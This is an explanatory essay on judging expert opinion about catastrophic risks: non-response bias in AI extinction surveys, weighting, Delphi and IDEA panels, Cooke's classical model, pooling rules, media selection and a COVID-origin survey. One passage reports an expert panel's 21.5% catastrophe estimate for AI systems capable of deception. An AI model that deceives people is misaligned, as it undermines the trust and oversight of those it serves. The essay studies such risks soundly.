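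Others found that the results didn't match what they heard from colleagues. A computer science professor who was sympathetic to worries about AI told lilly that people in the field seemed less concerned than the survey implied. Grace asked why such an impression should be less biased than a survey. Christiano's impression of academic opinion broadly matched the results.

### Respondents who had hardly thought about the subject

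Grace's best reply to the critics is that respondents with little interest in AI risk gave a median of 5% for extinction or disempowerment, the same as respondents overall. They said they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines either "very little" (for example, "I can't remember thinking about this") or "a little" (it had come up in conversation a few times). People who can barely remember thinking about a subject are unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey to promote their views about it.

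Only 10.3% of respondents called the subject a particular interest. Even if all of them gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance and took part only because of this interest, removing them would lower the share of respondents who gave it that chance from 57.8% to 53%. That is still a majority, so enthusiasts for AI safety did not produce the headline result by themselves.

This reply doesn't rule out selection bias among people with little interest in AI risk. Suppose 1,000 researchers have hardly thought about the subject, and 400 of them would put the risk at 5% or more. If 20% of those 400 respond but only 13.3% of the other 600, the survey gets about 80 answers from each group. The median then looks like 5%, although 60% of the 1,000 would have given a lower number. Response rates might differ in this way if people who feel vaguely uneasy about AI are slightly more curious about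 its future.

Setting aside the most interested respondents also does nothing to bring back well-informed sceptics who refused to take part. According to the preprint, people who had thought about the issue a lot gave a median of 9% on the extinction questions. That could mean that reflection makes people more worried, that worried people reflect more, or that thoughtful sceptics were less willing to answer. (One table in the preprint makes the gap look much larger, with 71% of this group giving more than 10% to an extremely bad outcome. But the next table puts the group's median for that outcome at 5%, so at least one of them must be wrong.)

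Christiano considered respondents' lack of thought a much bigger complication than non-response. Someone who has never considered a danger can still answer honestly, but the answer will be closer to a first reaction than to a specialist's judgement.

### Correcting for known differences

If one group is less likely to reply, an organiser can give each reply from that group more weight. AI Impacts, for example, could count each respondent from industry as about 1.6 people. This would barely change the extinction result, because the median was 5% in both industry and academia. Differences in response rate only cause bias when the groups' opinions also differ. Researchers who took their first degree in Asia gave a higher median, 10%, and people in Asia were somewhat less likely to reply, so correcting for that would raise the overall estimate.

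An older survey shows how much weighting can matter. In 2012 and 2013, Müller and Bostrom asked four groups how likely advanced AI was to have various long-run effects on humanity. The first two groups had attended conferences that Müller and Bostrom organised or hosted, and they replied far more often than the other two.

| Group | Invited | Replied | Mean chance of existential catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
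| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 88 | 49% | 18% |
| Conferences on human-level AI | 111 | 65% | 24% |
| Greek Association for Artificial Intelligence | 250 | 10% | 6% |
| 100 most-cited AI authors | 100 | 29% | 8% |

The published mean for all respondents was 18%. If each group instead counts in proportion to the number invited, the mean is

(88 × 18% + 111 × 24% + 250 × 6% + 100 × 8%) / 549 = 12%.

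Weighting alone lowers the original figure by a third, to 12%. This is not the opinion of the whole AI field, because nobody chose the four groups to represent it and the weights can't correct for selection within each group. The two technical groups were less worried than the other two, but their results might have been different if more of their members had replied.

Weighting works only for traits that the organiser can look up, and no staff page lists a person's view of extinction. The alternative is to pursue some of the people who stayed silent. Müller and Bostrom went back to 28 of them and got only three more answers, but in a small poll a phone call may do better. Say an organiser invites 60 virologists and 15 reply, of whom nine (60%) put the chance of a severe pandemic at 5% or more. She then picks 15 of the 45 others at random and phones them until ten have answered, and three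 of the ten (30%) agree. Her best estimate for the whole group is

(15 × 60% + 45 × 30%) / 60 = 37.5%.

This corresponds to a selection ratio of 2.5 in the original replies. Ten phone calls leave a wide margin of error, and the five people who still did not answer may differ from everyone who did, but she now has a measurement instead of a guess. Grace says AI Impacts could do something similar by paying some people much more than $50 and checking whether their answers differ.

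### What counts as a response

Two surveys can have very different response rates partly because their organisers count responses differently. For University College London's 2024 survey, which asked AI researchers about their greatest worry, O'Donovan and colleagues invited 99,516 people. Of these, 7,595 started the questionnaire, 5,318 completed it, and 4,260 both completed it and gave the consent needed for analysis. The response rate is 7.6%, 5.3% or 4.3%, depending on which group counts as having responded. The team reports 7.6%, which includes people who started but did not finish. Grace compares her own survey's 15% with a London figure of 4%, which counts only the questionnaires the team analysed.

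Her 15% response rate is a more generous measure because AI Impacts counted anyone who answered at least one question and excluded the 1,607 email addresses that bounced. The next table uses everyone invited as the base for both surveys.

| Stage | AI Impacts, 2023 | University College London, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 20,066 | 99,516 |
| Opened or started | 3,270 (16.3%) | 7,595 (7.6%) |
| Finished | 2,650 (13.2%) | 5,318 (5.3%) |

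On this basis, the AI Impacts response rate is two to two and a half times the London team's, rather than nearly four times. It is still clearly better, and the London team did not report comparing respondents with non-respondents.

Counting only people who finished a survey, rather than everyone who responded, can reverse a trend. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* had 738 responses from about 4,271 people, or 17%, so participation seems to have fallen to 15% the following year. But if only people who finished are counted, participation appears to have risen, from 536 people, or 12.5% of those contacted, in 2022 to 14.4% of working addresses in 2023.

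A higher response rate doesn't guarantee a better estimate. Suppose half of a field is worried about a risk. If 4% of both the worried and the unworried reply to a survey, then on average half of the respondents will be worried, which is the right share. If 80% of the worried and 40% of the unworried reply, the response rate is 60%, but two-thirds of the respondents will be worried.

### Checking a published poll

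Imagine a headline that says three-quarters of biosecurity specialists expect an engineered pandemic by 2050. The organisers emailed 400 people, 48 replied, and 36 of those agreed. A reader can check the claim in a few minutes:

- Look for the number of people invited and what the organisers counted as a reply. Here the response rate is 12%. Some polls, such as the 2024 nuclear survey, cannot have one because they recruited partly through advertisements.
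- Work out the worst-case bounds. The 36 who agreed are 9% of those invited, and 352 people did not reply, so the true share is between 9% and 97%.
- Divide the share who agree by the share who don't. This gives the selection ratio that would reduce the majority to an even split. For 75% against 25% it is 3, with 18% of those who agree replying and 6% of the others.
- Read the invitation and ask whether it could have produced that ratio. A threefold difference is easy to believe if the subject line was "Help us warn ministers about engineered pandemics", and much harder if it was "Ten-minute survey on laboratory practice".
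- See whether the organisers compared respondents with non-respondents on anything that tends to go with opinion, such as whether they work in a laboratory or a think tank.
- Compare early and late replies, if the data are public. Suppose that 25 of the 30 people who answered the first email agreed (83%), but only 11 of the 18 who needed a reminder did (61%). The people who never answered may well agree even less often.

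Without better evidence about the 352 specialists who did not reply, an accurate headline would say that 400 were invited, 48 replied, and 36 of those 48 expect an engineered pandemic by 2050.

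## Running a small structured panel and combining its answers

A poll takes a few minutes of each specialist's time. With several hours from each of about ten specialists, an organiser can also have them study the same evidence, compare their reasons and correct their mistakes. As *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures* explains, the group can then agree on one estimate through discussion, or someone can combine the members' separate estimates mathematically. The mathematical method lets members keep their own estimates instead of giving in to colleagues to reach agreement.

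### The Delphi method

In a Delphi study, specialists answer privately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers and reasons, and then answer again. Anonymity makes it easier for a junior researcher to disagree with a famous professor. The extra rounds also let people notice that they misread the question.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports on an unusually large panel of 272 AI experts from 37 countries. Each needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk and governance. In September 2025, the experts chose the risks they knew about from a list of 24. For each risk, they spread 100 percentage points across five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. In October, the team showed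 them charts of the group's answers along with the anonymous comments, and let them revise their answers. The team repeated this in November, and 214 people completed all three rounds.

"Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so an event that killed nobody could count. Assuming that governments and companies take no new precautions, the experts' average estimate of the chance of catastrophe was at least 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. The highest average was 21.5%, for AI systems with dangerous capabilities such as deception or weapons design. It fell to 12% when the experts assumed cost-effective precautions.

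Experts disagreed most about the severity of the most extreme outcomes. Most expected typical harms to be "substantial", but they differed sharply over the probability of catastrophe, especially for risks with no historical record. An average of 21.5% could mean that everyone gave roughly that number, or that 16 of 20 experts said 5% and the other four said 87.5%.

These differences matter because unlikely, extreme outcomes can account for most of the expected harm. The study defines a substantial harm as one that causes at most 99 casualties. If an expert moves one percentage point of probability from that outcome to a catastrophe with a million deaths, the expected toll rises by about 10,000 deaths. Two experts can therefore agree about the typical outcome and still differ greatly on how much a risk matters.

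The experts also rated who was most vulnerable to each risk, on a five-point scale. The team declared a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and more than 60% were exactly on it. When the median was "extremely vulnerable", 81% of the ratings met this rule, compared with 14% when it was "moderately vulnerable". Part of that contrast comes from the rule, because the median can be at the top of the scale only if at least half the experts chose the top option, which is already close to 60%. Far fewer need to choose the middle option for the median to fall there.

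The panel had the usual recruitment problems, as some members had nominated themselves and 79% were from Europe or North America. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, all of whom claimed expertise in it, and they may have been especially worried about their own subject. The scale also had no category for a loss of $50 billion, which was too large to count as severe and too small to count as catastrophic. Even so, the study is good evidence that specialists can exchange reasons for three months and still disagree widely about the worst outcomes.

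### The IDEA protocol

IDEA (investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate) is a version of Delphi with more conversation. According to *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used it to rank emerging issues in biotechnology, participants try to agree on what the terms mean but do not seek consensus on the answers, and their scores stay anonymous throughout.

Jiang, Baribeau and colleagues (2026), in *A primer on expert elicitation with IDEA*, give practical instructions for researchers who study rare diseases, another field with few data. They recommend 10 to 20 experts and allow two weeks to four months for preparation, then two to six weeks for the exercise itself. Adapted to a panel on pandemics, the steps are:

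1. **Investigate.** Everyone receives the same folder of evidence, tries a practice question and answers the real ones privately.
2. **Discuss.** The facilitator shows the anonymous answers and asks why they differ, without letting one or two people dominate. Jiang and colleagues found 15 minutes enough for two quantities.
3. **Estimate.** Everyone answers again, still privately.
4. **Aggregate.** An analyst combines the second set of answers and sends the result to the members to check.

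The protocol asks about each quantity in four parts. An organiser who wants to know how many laboratory infections a country will record next year would ask:

- What is the lowest plausible number?
- What is the highest plausible number?
- What is your best estimate?
- How confident are you, from 50% to 100%, that the true number will fall between your lowest and highest?

People choose different levels of confidence, so the analyst rescales their ranges to a common level, often 80%. If b is the best estimate, l the lowest, u the highest and c the stated confidence in per cent, the new limits are

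lower = b − (b − l) × 80/c
upper = b + (u − b) × 80/c.

Suppose one officer expects 20 infections and is 60% confident that the number will be between 12 and 40. Rescaled to 80% confidence, her range is about 9 to 47. A colleague also expects 20 but is 90% confident of a number between 10 and 45, so his rescaled range is about 11 to 42. He is the more certain of the two, even though he gave the wider range. The rescaling is crude and can produce impossible values, such as a negative number of infections, so members should see their new ranges and correct them in the second round.

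The confidence question works less well for a single event, such as a pandemic that kills at least 10 million people by 2036, because people can later check whether the event happened but not what its probability had been. For such events, it is simpler to ask experts only for their lowest, highest and best estimates of the probability.

The result also depends on how the analyst combines ranges. Suppose one person expects between 1 and 3 infections and another between 7 and 9. If the analyst averages the lower limits and then the upper limits, the result is 4 to 6, which neither person believes. If the analyst instead averages the two people's whole distributions, giving each half the weight, the result still includes both ranges. Jiang and colleagues report mixed evidence on which approach is more accurate, but averaging the limits is easier to do and explain.

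Hemming, Walshe and colleagues (2018), in *Eliciting improved quantitative judgements using the IDEA protocol*, tested the procedure against real outcomes. They randomly divided 76 people into eight groups and asked them, mostly by email, to predict 14 measurements on Australia's Great Barrier Reef, 13 of which the team could later check. Of the 44 people who changed at least one best estimate after the discussion, 36 became more accurate overall. In a typical group, the 80% ranges contained the true value for 69% of the questions in the first round and 77% in the second. Six of the eight groups were ultimately more accurate than three-quarters of the individuals.

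Some of the improvement came from catching plain mistakes. One participant predicted 60 starfish per two-minute reef survey, noticed the error during the discussion and changed the answer to 0.6. The true number was 0.14.

The study had no control group, so some people might have improved just by looking at their answers a second time. Predicting measurements of a well-studied reef a few months ahead is also much easier than judging an unprecedented catastrophe. The results are still useful for planning a panel. Groups of five to nine did as well as the full group of 58 who finished, and neither years of experience nor self-rated expertise predicted accuracy. Roughly a quarter of participants dropped out between rounds, so an organiser who wants nine people at the end should start with 12.

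AI researchers have begun to use IDEA too. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) break the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks into the number of attackers, the number of attempts each makes in a year, the chance that each stage succeeds, and the damage from a successful attack. Experts give a most likely value and a range for each part. A computer then draws values from those ranges many times to produce a range for the total damage. This takes more work than multiplying the most likely values, but it shows how uncertain the total is.

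### Cooke's classical model

IDEA usually gives every member the same weight. The classical model, which the mathematician Roger Cooke developed in the 1980s, gives more weight to people who do well on test questions. The analyst knows the answers to these questions, or soon will, but the experts do not. For each question, an expert gives three values that they think the truth has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four ranges, which should contain the truth 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time.

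The two scores, which *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) also describes, are called calibration and information. For calibration, let pᵢ be the expected shares (0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05) and sᵢ the shares of the q test questions in which the truth actually fell in each range. The analyst calculates

D = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)
C = the probability that a chi-squared variable with three degrees of freedom is at least 2qD.

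C is roughly the chance that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly through bad luck. It is close to 1 for good calibration and close to 0 for very poor calibration.

The information score rewards precise answers. The analyst sets a scale for each question that runs slightly beyond the lowest and highest values anyone gave. If rᵢ is the share of that scale covered by an expert's range i, then

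I = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/rᵢ),

averaged over the questions. An expert's weight is C × I, or zero if C is below a chosen cut-off. The analyst then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.

The next table compares two invented experts who answer ten test questions. For simplicity, each gives ranges of the same size every time.

| | Cautious expert | Bold expert |
|---|---|---|
| True answers in the four ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 3, 2, 2, 3 |
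| Calibration, C | 0.83 | 0.0018 |
| The three values, on a scale of 0 to 100 | 10, 30, 70 | 25, 30, 35 |
| Information, I | 0.29 | 1.77 |
| C × I | 0.24 | 0.0032 |
| Share of the weight | 99% | 1% |

The bold expert scores six times higher on information, but this hardly matters because the truth fell outside their 90% range in six cases out of ten. With a cut-off of 0.05, they would get no weight.

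Some evidence suggests that the scores reflect real knowledge. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) describes an experiment by Cooke and Louis Goossens in which teachers at a technical training institution scored significantly better than their students on both measures. In 45 cases, Cooke and Goossens also compared performance weights with equal weights and with relying on the best expert alone. Hemming and colleagues cite a later review of 73 studies in support of performance weights.

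The dispute is about whether the weights still help with new questions. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* points out that the 45 comparisons judged success on the same test questions, and by the same measure, that had set the weights: the product of calibration and information. This favours Cooke's method even if experts differ only in luck. If ten equally skilled people answer ten test questions with ranges that each have an even chance of containing the truth, the luckiest person will capture about 7.4 true answers on average. On the next ten questions, that person will average five, like everyone else.

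*Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (2026) tested the weights on 40 new questions in simulated panels. The basic weights reduced the error by 13–19% compared with equal weights. But when the analyst chose the cut-off that made the combined answer score best on the test questions, one or two experts got nearly all the weight, and most or all of the advantage over equal weights disappeared. Closely related test questions were also a problem, because an expert who misjudged one tended to misjudge the others. In one such setting, 25.5% of the well-calibrated experts got a calibration score below 0.05, when only about 5% should have.

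For catastrophic risks, good test questions are also hard to find. An organiser could ask virologists about the size of past outbreaks or next year's laboratory infections, but someone who knows those figures may be no better at judging an unprecedented pandemic. With only a few test questions, it is safer to weight the experts equally for the main result. The organiser can publish the weighted result next to it, and a large gap between the two is a reason to check which experts got most of the weight.

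### The 2024 survey of nuclear specialists

In 2024 the Forecasting Research Institute and the Open Nuclear Network, a programme that tries to reduce nuclear risk, ran the largest survey on nuclear war. The team was well funded and relied on private answers alone. They asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045.

In preparatory interviews, Williams and colleagues asked specialists questions such as what would probably have happened if their estimate of the risk had risen a lot by 2030. Two researchers then picked out possible points of disagreement from the transcripts, such as whether China would invade Taiwan, and turned them into forecasting questions.

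To find people in different camps, the team asked each candidate to name two people who would largely agree with them and two who would largely disagree. Of the 239 people who registered as experts, 171 had the required experience, which was five years of relevant work, or two years plus a relevant graduate degree. In the end, 110 of these experts and 41 superforecasters completed the first survey, on the causes of nuclear war, and 109 experts and 39 superforecasters completed the second, on policies to prevent it.

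| Group | Median | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| 110 specialists | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| 41 superforecasters | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| 401 members of the public | 10% | 1% to 35% |

Participants also estimated how certain events would change the risk. The median expert gave a 25% chance of a Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2030, and experts who assessed its effect would typically multiply their estimate of nuclear catastrophe by 2.3 if it happened. Someone who starts at 5% would then rise to 11.5%. To be consistent, that person must also put the risk at about 2.8% without an invasion, since 0.25 × 11.5% + 0.75 × 2.8% is about 5%.

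Many people found this difficult. Someone who gives a probability of 5% overall, 8% with an invasion and 6% without one has contradicted themselves, because the overall figure has to lie between the other two. The researchers discarded at least one incoherent answer from a third of the participants, although these answers made up less than 5% of all the forecasts analysed. In a live panel, the facilitator can point out the contradiction and let the person decide which number to change.

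The study also tested how well experts could predict their colleagues' answers. The third of experts who were worst at predicting the expert median for nuclear catastrophe gave a median estimate of 25%, compared with 2% for the best third. Giving the worst predictors less weight would therefore lower the combined estimate, but weighting experts by how well they predicted colleagues' views on events before 2030 would raise it, because those who did well on that test tended to give higher estimates of catastrophe.

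Williams and colleagues list several other limits. The surveys were only in English, and most of the experts came from universities and think tanks, with few from government. The list of policies leaned towards arms control, although some specialists think stronger arsenals would lower the risk. The study also had no discussion round, so the 5% summarizes separate opinions, and debate might have changed it.

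### The Carnegie workshops on escalation

The Carnegie Endowment's pilot study did include discussion. Kwong, Bartoux and Acton (2025), in *Forecasting Nuclear Escalation Risks*, describe three one-day workshops in 2024, on possible conflicts between the United States and North Korea, Russia or China. The 36 participants included nuclear experts, country specialists and skilled forecasters. Each scenario was set in 2029 and began with an incident that had killed 25 people. From there, the crisis could escalate through five stages:

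1. another 100 deaths
2. a nuclear alert by the adversary
3. nuclear use by the adversary in the region
4. nuclear use by the United States
5. a nuclear strike by the adversary on a US state

Participants estimated the chance of moving from each stage to the next and could add transitions that skipped stages. They discussed their reasons but kept their numbers secret, so that nobody would copy a colleague's estimate.

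In one of the China scenarios, participants' estimates of the chance of a strike on a US state differed by twenty orders of magnitude. If that crisis happened once a second, one participant's estimate would imply an all-out nuclear war after about 11 seconds, while another's would imply a typical wait of more than 2,000 times the age of the universe.

Multiplication explains part of this spread. A person who gives each of the five steps a 10% chance gets a total of 1 in 100,000, while a person who gives each step 1% gets 1 in 10 billion, so a tenfold difference at each step becomes a 100,000-fold difference overall. Kwong and colleagues argue that the uncertainty comes from real disagreement about escalation and not from the method. The participants did disagree, but the format probably made their disagreement look larger, because few people would write down a number like 1 in 10 billion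 if asked directly. Some participants also struggled with conditional probabilities.

The participants' estimates also conflicted with what they had said. They had emphasised how hard it is to predict the course of a crisis, and there were 16 possible routes to a strike on a US state. Yet on average, their estimates gave the route they considered most likely a 70–75% chance of being the one followed if such a strike happened. For any given scenario, the group had between five and eight different favourites, so most of these confident judgements must have been wrong.

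Kwong and colleagues regret using a different conflict at each workshop, because they could not tell whether the scenario or the participants caused the differences in results. An organiser with enough specialists can avoid this by giving two separate groups the same questions. Kwong and colleagues also advise forecasters to round such estimates to one significant figure, or even to the nearest power of ten, and to state the uncertainty prominently.

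### Three ways to combine five answers

Suppose five specialists put the chance of a severe pandemic at 0.1%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%. The mean is 13.2%, and the person who said 50% contributes 10 of those 13.2 percentage points. The median, the middle answer, is 5%.

A third method takes the geometric mean of the odds, where odds are the probability that the event happens divided by the probability that it does not. The five odds are about 0.001, 0.0101, 0.0526, 0.111 and 1. Multiplying them together and taking the fifth root gives 0.0358. Dividing that by 1.0358 gives a probability of 3.5%.

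Changing one answer at a time shows what each rule is sensitive to.

| Change | Mean | Median | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 5% | 3.5% |
| 50% becomes 90% | 21.2% | 5% | 5.3% |
| 0.1% becomes 0.0001% | 13.2% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 5% becomes 2% | 12.6% | 2% | 2.9% |

The mean makes sense if each of the five specialists is equally likely to be the one who understands the danger correctly. The overall probability is then the average of their answers, and the person who said 50% should influence it a great deal. But the mean also lets one careless or attention-seeking member shift the result a lot.

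The median resists extreme answers at both ends and is easy to explain. Williams and colleagues chose it for these reasons, and because in their earlier work it was never the highest or lowest of the methods they compared. But it ignores how far away the other answers are, and in a small panel it can depend on one person in the middle, as the last row shows. Medians for separate outcomes also may not add up to 100%, so Williams and colleagues switched to means when participants divided 100% among several possible conflicts.

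The geometric mean of odds treats the difference between 0.1% and 1% as about as important as the difference between 1% and 10%, which suits small risks. It also gives the same result whether the organiser combines the answers before or after the experts update on new evidence. If a discovery doubles everyone's odds, the pooled odds also double, and the estimate rises from 3.5% to 6.7% either way. The arithmetic mean is 23.4% if the organiser combines first and 19.3% if everyone updates first.

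But with this method, one tiny answer can greatly lower the result, and a single zero makes it zero. This is a serious drawback for rare catastrophes, because people often have trouble telling very small probabilities apart. An organiser might reasonably choose the median as the main figure and report the other two alongside it. The organiser should make this choice, like the rule for who counts as an expert, before the answers come in.

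### Specialists who rely on the same sources

Ten specialists who have all read the same influential report provide fewer than ten independent opinions. The design effect, which measured the loss of information from referral chains, applies to them too. If the correlation between any two members' errors is 0.5, ten members provide about as much information as 1.8 independent people, and a hundred provide as much as just under two. Adding more members of the same school of thought therefore adds very little, and one person who works from different evidence may be worth more than dozens of them.

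Shared sources also affect how far the pooled estimate should move. Suppose two specialists both start at 1%, and each then finds evidence that multiplies the odds by ten. Each now says about 9%, and all three pooling rules return 9%. That is correct if they found the same evidence, but if their evidence was independent, the odds should go up a hundredfold, which gives about 50%. Any averaging rule returns 9% in both cases, so the organiser has to ask people what their estimates are based on.

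A simple way to check for shared evidence is to ask each member to name the two or three sources that influenced them most. If the specialists who answered 5%, 10% and 50% all relied on one model of how viruses spread, and the two who answered 0.1% and 1% used different evidence, the organiser could average the first three answers (21.7%) and then average that result with the other two. The mean falls from 13.2% to 7.6%. Treating three overlapping opinions as one probably gives them too little weight, but it shows how much the original figure depends on a single model.

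### When to report only the spread

Any single figure can be misleading when a panel is sharply divided. If six members say 1% and six say 40%, the median is 20.5%, halfway between the two middle answers, although nobody on the panel believes anything close to that. It is more accurate to report the even split and explain what each half believes.

Kantor (2019), in *Soft Triangles for Expert Aggregation*, warns against charts that suggest a false consensus. He combines the ranges of six invented experts into one curve. The curve keeps several peaks, a useful sign of disagreement, but it merges two experts who both put the middle of their range at 60%. Plotting each expert's answer as a separate line avoids this.

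An organiser should also leave out the single figure if members still understand the question differently after the discussion, or if their answers differ by many powers of ten, as at the Carnegie workshops. It should also be left out if the reader's decision would depend on the pooling rule. With the five answers above, a government that acts on any risk over 10% would act if given the mean but not if given the median.

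Some decisions do not need a pooled estimate. If a vaccine stockpile is worth its price whenever the chance of a severe pandemic is above 0.05%, all five specialists' estimates justify buying it, including the estimate of only 0.1%.

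## Judging what journalists report about expert opinion

Most people learn what specialists think from the news, where a journalist has already chosen which specialists to quote. In September 2026, Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* presented nine AI experts who warned that AI could kill everyone very soon. Four days later, TechRadar published *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, with a page title about why experts question an AI slowdown. Both articles can be accurate, since someone can fear AI and still doubt that a slowdown would work. But Zeteo picked its nine experts because they were alarmed, and neither article can show what most specialists believe.

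### How a reporter comes to write "experts say"

A reporter on a deadline usually starts with specialists they already know, people quoted in other articles, and names from a press office. Some never reply, perhaps because they are busy or their employer forbids interviews. Among those who do talk, one gives a vivid sentence and another a careful paragraph full of qualifications. An editor then shortens the article, and the careful paragraph is easy to cut.

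A small advantage at each stage soon becomes a large one. If alarmed specialists are 1.3 times as likely as calmer ones to get a call, and have the same advantage in replying, in saying something quotable and in surviving the edit, they are 1.3⁴, or about 2.9, times as likely to appear in the article. This is the same selection ratio that distorts surveys, and the same formula corrects for it. Suppose that six of the eight experts in an article are alarmed, and that alarmed specialists were three times as likely to be in it. The estimate for the whole field is then

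0.75 / (0.75 + 3 × 0.25) = 50%, not 75%.

Eight people is also a very small sample. Even if the reporter had drawn them at random, the Wilson interval for six out of eight would run from 41% to 93%. With a selection ratio of three, the interval becomes 19% to 81%, so the article provides almost no evidence about whether most of the field is alarmed.

Alarmed specialists may also be less likely than others to be quoted. If they were only a third as likely, the same eight quotations would imply that 90% of the field was alarmed. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic set off much of the September coverage, wrote that senior people in the industry tone down their fears for the press. Academics may hold back for a different reason. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), which includes an academic's account of an AI safety event that October, describes university researchers as still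 somewhat more cautious about speculation than others. It traces this to the "AI winters", periods when researchers had a bad reputation because of earlier promises they could not keep. Researchers who avoid predictions are less useful to reporters who need one for a story.

The University College London team that surveyed AI researchers in 2024 thought that prominence mattered more than alarm in determining whose views were heard. The team complained that researchers' varied views were "drowned out by the loud voices of a few powerful people", including company leaders and self-proclaimed experts (Tech Brew, 2025). This is a reason to check whether the same few names keep appearing, because ten articles that all quote the same three people contain only three people's opinions.

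Headlines, which reporters often don't write themselves, can broaden a claim further. Chivers (2026) covered Coxon's resignation under the headline *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, but the summary beneath it mentions only one researcher. Others spoke out that week, so the plural may have been fair, but readers should still check how many researchers an article names.

### False balance

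Journalists also learn to give both sides of a dispute. This is fair when specialists are divided. But when nearly all of them agree, quoting one from each side makes the field look split, which critics call false balance.

*Balance as Bias* (Boykoff and Boykoff, 2004) examined a random sample of 636 articles on global warming published in four leading American newspapers between 1988 and 2002. About 53% gave roughly equal attention to the view that humans contribute to warming and the view that natural changes explain it. Another 35% included both views but emphasised the human contribution, 6% presented only the human contribution, and 6% mainly expressed doubt about it. Climate scientists were nowhere near evenly divided, so more than half of the articles misrepresented expert opinion.

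Newspaper coverage of climate change has improved since the 1990s. McAllister and colleagues (2021) checked nearly 5,000 articles published between 2005 and 2019 in five English-speaking countries, and judged that about 90% represented human-caused climate change accurately. False balance about climate change in the 1990s is therefore weak evidence that today's coverage of another subject has the same fault.

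Petersen, Vincent and Westerling (2019) compared the media visibility of 386 prominent climate contrarians and 386 prominent climate scientists. The contrarians appeared in 49% more media articles overall, but only 1% more in mainstream outlets. The comparison probably exaggerates any media preference for contrarians, because many of them were selected for their public activity, while the scientists were selected for their research. Still, nearly equal visibility in mainstream outlets is far more than the contrarians' share of the field would justify.

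An article that quotes one expert from each side can mislead readers about how much experts agree, even if it also gives the correct percentages. In experiments by Koehler (2016), everyone saw how many experts on a panel took each side of an issue, and some people also read a comment from one expert on each side. Those who read the comments were worse at telling issues with strong agreement from issues without it, and perceived less agreement overall.

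A critic needs to know how specialists are divided before accusing an article of false balance. There was good evidence of this for climate change, but there is none for many catastrophic risks, so someone who complains of false balance may just be assuming that their own side is the majority. Researchers' estimates of the chance of extinction from AI range from near zero to above 50%, so quoting one worried and one unworried researcher is a reasonable way to show that they disagree, though it can't show how many are on each side.

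### What reporters can find out

Reporters also have advantages over pollsters. They can speak to rival camps in the same week and put each side's best argument to the other. They can hear views that someone would not sign or enter on an employer's computer. They can also publish sooner. The newest published figures in the AI Impacts series date from 2023, whereas Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) described how much AI's autonomy and hacking ability, and therefore the basis for specialists' estimates, had changed within the past year. Perrigo's *The AI Tipping Point* (2026) reported growing alarm inside the industry within a week of Coxon's resignation.

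A reporter's sense of how expert alarm is changing can be more reliable than their sense of how many experts are alarmed. Suppose a reporter's contacts are always skewed by a selection ratio of three. If the alarmed share of those contacts rises from 50% to 75%, the formula implies that the alarmed share of the field rose from 25% to 50%. The reporter overestimates the share both times but is right that alarm has grown a lot.

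This works only if the ratio stays the same, and a dramatic event can change it. In an evenly divided field, a reporter who had been hearing from a fair mix might start to hear mostly from alarmed people after a famous resignation. If the ratio rises from one to three, the alarmed share of the reporter's contacts goes from 50% to 75% although nobody has changed their mind. In the autumn of 2026, experts' views may have changed, or the ratio may have, or both. A reporter can help to tell which by asking people they interviewed a year earlier whether their views have changed.

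### The origin of COVID-19

Specialists disagree about whether the COVID-19 pandemic began with natural transmission from an animal to a human or with a research accident. The answer matters for judging the risk of future pandemics. For four years, the press described expert opinion on the question without a good survey.

In February 2020 a Washington Post headline called a senator's suggestion that COVID-19 had a laboratory origin a conspiracy theory that was "already debunked". The next month, Andersen and colleagues (2020) wrote in *The Proximal Origin of SARS-CoV-2* that they did not consider any laboratory scenario plausible, and many reporters treated the paper as the view of the whole field. In May 2021, however, 18 scientists argued in a letter to *Science* that a natural origin and a laboratory origin both remained viable. The Post then removed the word "debunked" and acknowledged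 that nobody had determined the origin. In February 2023 the Wall Street Journal reported that the US Energy Department considered a laboratory leak most likely, though with low confidence.

The political philosopher and filmmaker John Halstead was making a documentary about the origin of COVID-19. He had heard many claims about what most experts thought but found "no hard data to back it up", as Medical Brief quotes him. He approached the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a think tank, and co-wrote the resulting survey, *The Origin and Implications of the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Ackerman, Behlendorf and colleagues, 2024). It describes earlier evidence on expert opinion as ad hoc, because it came from experts who spoke up or were approached by journalists.

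The team invited 1,138 specialists, mostly virologists and epidemiologists, and got usable answers from 168 in 47 countries. It set the number from each region according to that region's scientific output. The answers were anonymous even to the team, so that nobody had to fear an employer or a government. For the same reason, the team left out countries that Freedom House rates "not free", including China and Russia.

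On average, the respondents gave a 77% chance of a natural origin and a 21% chance of a research accident. The median for a natural origin was higher, at 90%, because a minority with strong doubts pulled down the average. Of the 168 respondents, 136 thought a natural origin more likely than not, including 42 who were at least 96% sure of it. The other 32 put it at 50% or less.

A journalist could accurately report from these data either that the typical expert was 90% sure of a natural origin or that one expert in five thought another origin at least as likely, but readers need both facts. An article that quoted one specialist from each side would suggest an even split, although the survey found only 32 experts who thought another origin at least as likely and 136 who did not, a ratio of 1 to 4.25.

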